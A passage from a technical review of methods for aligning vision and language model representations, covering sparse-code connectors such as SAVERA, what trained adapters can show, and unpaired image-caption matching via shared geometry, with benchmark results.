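The comparison with earlier methods is less fair. Kravets and colleagues report improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement, but they compare VISTA using DINOv2 with methods that use CLIP. When VISTA also used CLIP, it did worse than both earlier methods and worse than an adapter without the SAE term. They attribute this to CLIP's poor localisation. When a feature for an object was active, the patch that activated it most strongly was on the object 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP, so with CLIP, editing the object's patches often misses the relevant ones.

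### Aligning sparse codes between frozen models

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, connect DINOv2-Large to the language model Vicuna-7B through a shared sparse code. A single encoder with 16,384 features processes both image patches and caption tokens, with a target of about 64 active features. A small non-linear network, the *bridge*, turns the image codes into codes closer to those of text. The first stage of training minimises

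loss = captioning error + reconstruction error + sparsity penalty + pair loss + profile loss

The pair loss compares whole images and captions. Each combination gets a score r, which is higher the more similar the two codes are, and adds ln(1 + e^(−r)) to the loss if the image and caption belong together and ln(1 + e^r) if they don't. The profile loss compares single features. Let C_kj be the correlation, over many matching pairs, between feature k's activation for the image and feature j's activation for the caption. The loss includes

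a · Σ_k (1 − C_kk)² + b · Σ_{k≠j} C_kj²

with weights a and b, plus a contrastive term with the same aim. It pushes each feature to be active for an image and its own caption, and discourages correlations between different features.

A second stage adds a network that combines the original image code, the bridge's code and the user's prompt, and corrects the vectors that go to Vicuna. Shen and colleagues trained all the connectors below on the same captioned pictures and tested them on COCO. CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles those that people wrote:

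| Connector | CIDEr | Captions that name an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | 0.29 | 21.6% |
| Orthogonal map | 0.35 | 18.7% |
| Two-layer network | 0.47 | 11.3% |
| Pixel-Unshuffle, which merges neighbouring patches | 0.51 | 13.8% |
| SAVERA, first stage only | 0.50 | 13.7% |
| SAVERA | 0.56 | 9.1% |

On POPE, SAVERA reached 83%, compared with 74% for the best other connector. But sparsity seems to contribute little. Removing the shared sparse encoder lowered CIDEr only from 0.56 to 0.54, and without the second stage SAVERA did no better than Pixel-Unshuffle. Because the profile loss trains for agreement, that agreement isn't evidence that the two models already shared those features, as with the penalties for CLIP's SAEs.

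The two simplest connectors were a linear projection and an orthogonal map, which is a rotation or reflection. An orthogonal map is a special case of a linear map, so the linear projection should have been able to score at least as high. It scored lower, which suggests that training didn't find the best matrix. The difference between 0.29 and the non-linear scores therefore probably exaggerates how much is lost by using a linear map.

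Shen and colleagues also replaced the bridge with each kind of map. The captions' CIDEr scores were 0.32 with the linear map, 0.40 with the orthogonal one and 0.50 with the non-linear network. The captions mentioned similar shares of the objects in the pictures, at 35%, 37% and 38% respectively. The differences were larger for activities. Captions mentioned surfing in 72% of the relevant images with the non-linear network and 59% with the orthogonal map, and the gaps for cycling, baseball and riding a horse were about 10 points each. Perhaps a linear map carries over a list of objects well but loses some information about how they are related.

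### What a trained adapter can prove

These results show that a useful linear map exists, but not that the image and language models arranged attributes similarly before the adapter was trained. The formula for W works for any arrangement of attributes in the image model, provided that linear probes can read them. The adapter learns from the captions which direction in one model corresponds to which direction in the other. A matrix from DINOv2-Large's 1,024 coordinates to Vicuna's 4,096 has 4.2 million adjustable numbers, so the adapter can rearrange the image features a great deal.

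Success on new images still supports part of the explanation of alignment, because it requires the image model to encode attributes in a readable form and the language model to be able to use them. But a trained adapter doesn't test the further claim that shared attributes produce similar neighbourhoods.

Orthogonal maps, such as Li and colleagues' rotation, are better evidence because they preserve the angles between vectors. But Li and colleagues still needed known pairs to compute their rotation.

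### Matching without pairs

If two models have similar enough geometry, we should be able to match their vectors without any paired examples. In the opening example of the bridge, the chapel and the tunnel, the cosines between the three vectors were 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in both models. Even if the photographs were unlabelled, the one with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the other two would have to be the bridge.

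Real similarities match only roughly, and the number of possible pairings grows very fast. There are 3.6 million ways to pair ten images with ten captions, and about 10³² for thirty. In 2025, Schnaus and colleagues matched images and text in this way in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, but only for the average vectors of whole classes. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, extend the idea to large sets of individual images and captions:

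1. Subtract each model's average vector and rescale all vectors to length 1.
2. Sort a random sample of images into 30 clusters by similarity, and do the same for a sample of captions.
3. Search for the pairing of image clusters with caption clusters that gives the highest CKA between their centres. This uses only similarities within each model.
4. Repeat this 30 times with new samples, and combine the results into provisional pairs of images and captions.
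5. Compute the orthogonal map that brings these pairs closest together. Then use the map to choose better pairs, and repeat 100 times.

This method avoids the objection to trained adapters. It doesn't use images paired with captions, and its orthogonal map preserves angles, so any match has to come from similarities already present in both models.

Schnaus and colleagues tested 21 combinations of seven vision models and three language models on COCO. They measured the average share of candidates that were closer to an item than its true partner, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for guessing. Their method, which uses no image-text pairs, averaged 0.154, and the best earlier one averaged 0.223. A score of 0.154 is clearly better than guessing but still imprecise, since about 154 of 1,000 candidates would be closer than the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, scored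 0.0006, or fewer than one in 1,000.

It was also good enough for some classification. On CIFAR-10, the method chose the right class 47% of the time on average without any labelled images, compared with 10% for guessing. One combination, DINOv2-Base with Qwen3-8B, reached 80%. With the models used in the 2025 paper, accuracy rose from 37% to 69%.

COCO's images and captions cover exactly the same scenes, which could make their clusters unusually easy to match. When Schnaus and colleagues took the captions from another collection, the average score worsened to 0.236, still far better than guessing. Both collections describe everyday scenes, but much of the text on the web doesn't describe anything visible, and the researchers expect that text to share less structure with images.

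How well the method worked depended strongly on how similar the two models were. Pairs of models with higher CKA, a measure of this similarity, were easier to match, and the method failed on pairs with very different geometry. Calculating CKA requires matched items, so someone without them has no reliable way to tell whether the result is right.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried stitching in the opposite direction, from text to images. They trained an image generator on DINOv2's vectors without any captions, then gave it captions converted with their unpaired map. The pictures showed roughly the right kind of object and scene but often lacked the details. Adding up to 100 known pairs made individual objects more accurate. An image generator can thus use vectors from a text model even without any matched captions and pictures.

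The method uses dense vectors and matches clusters, so its results don't require the shared structure to consist of separate attributes. One could test the connection between the shared structure and separate attributes by training an SAE on each model, applying the unpaired map to the image features' directions, and checking whether they land near text features that are active for the same things.
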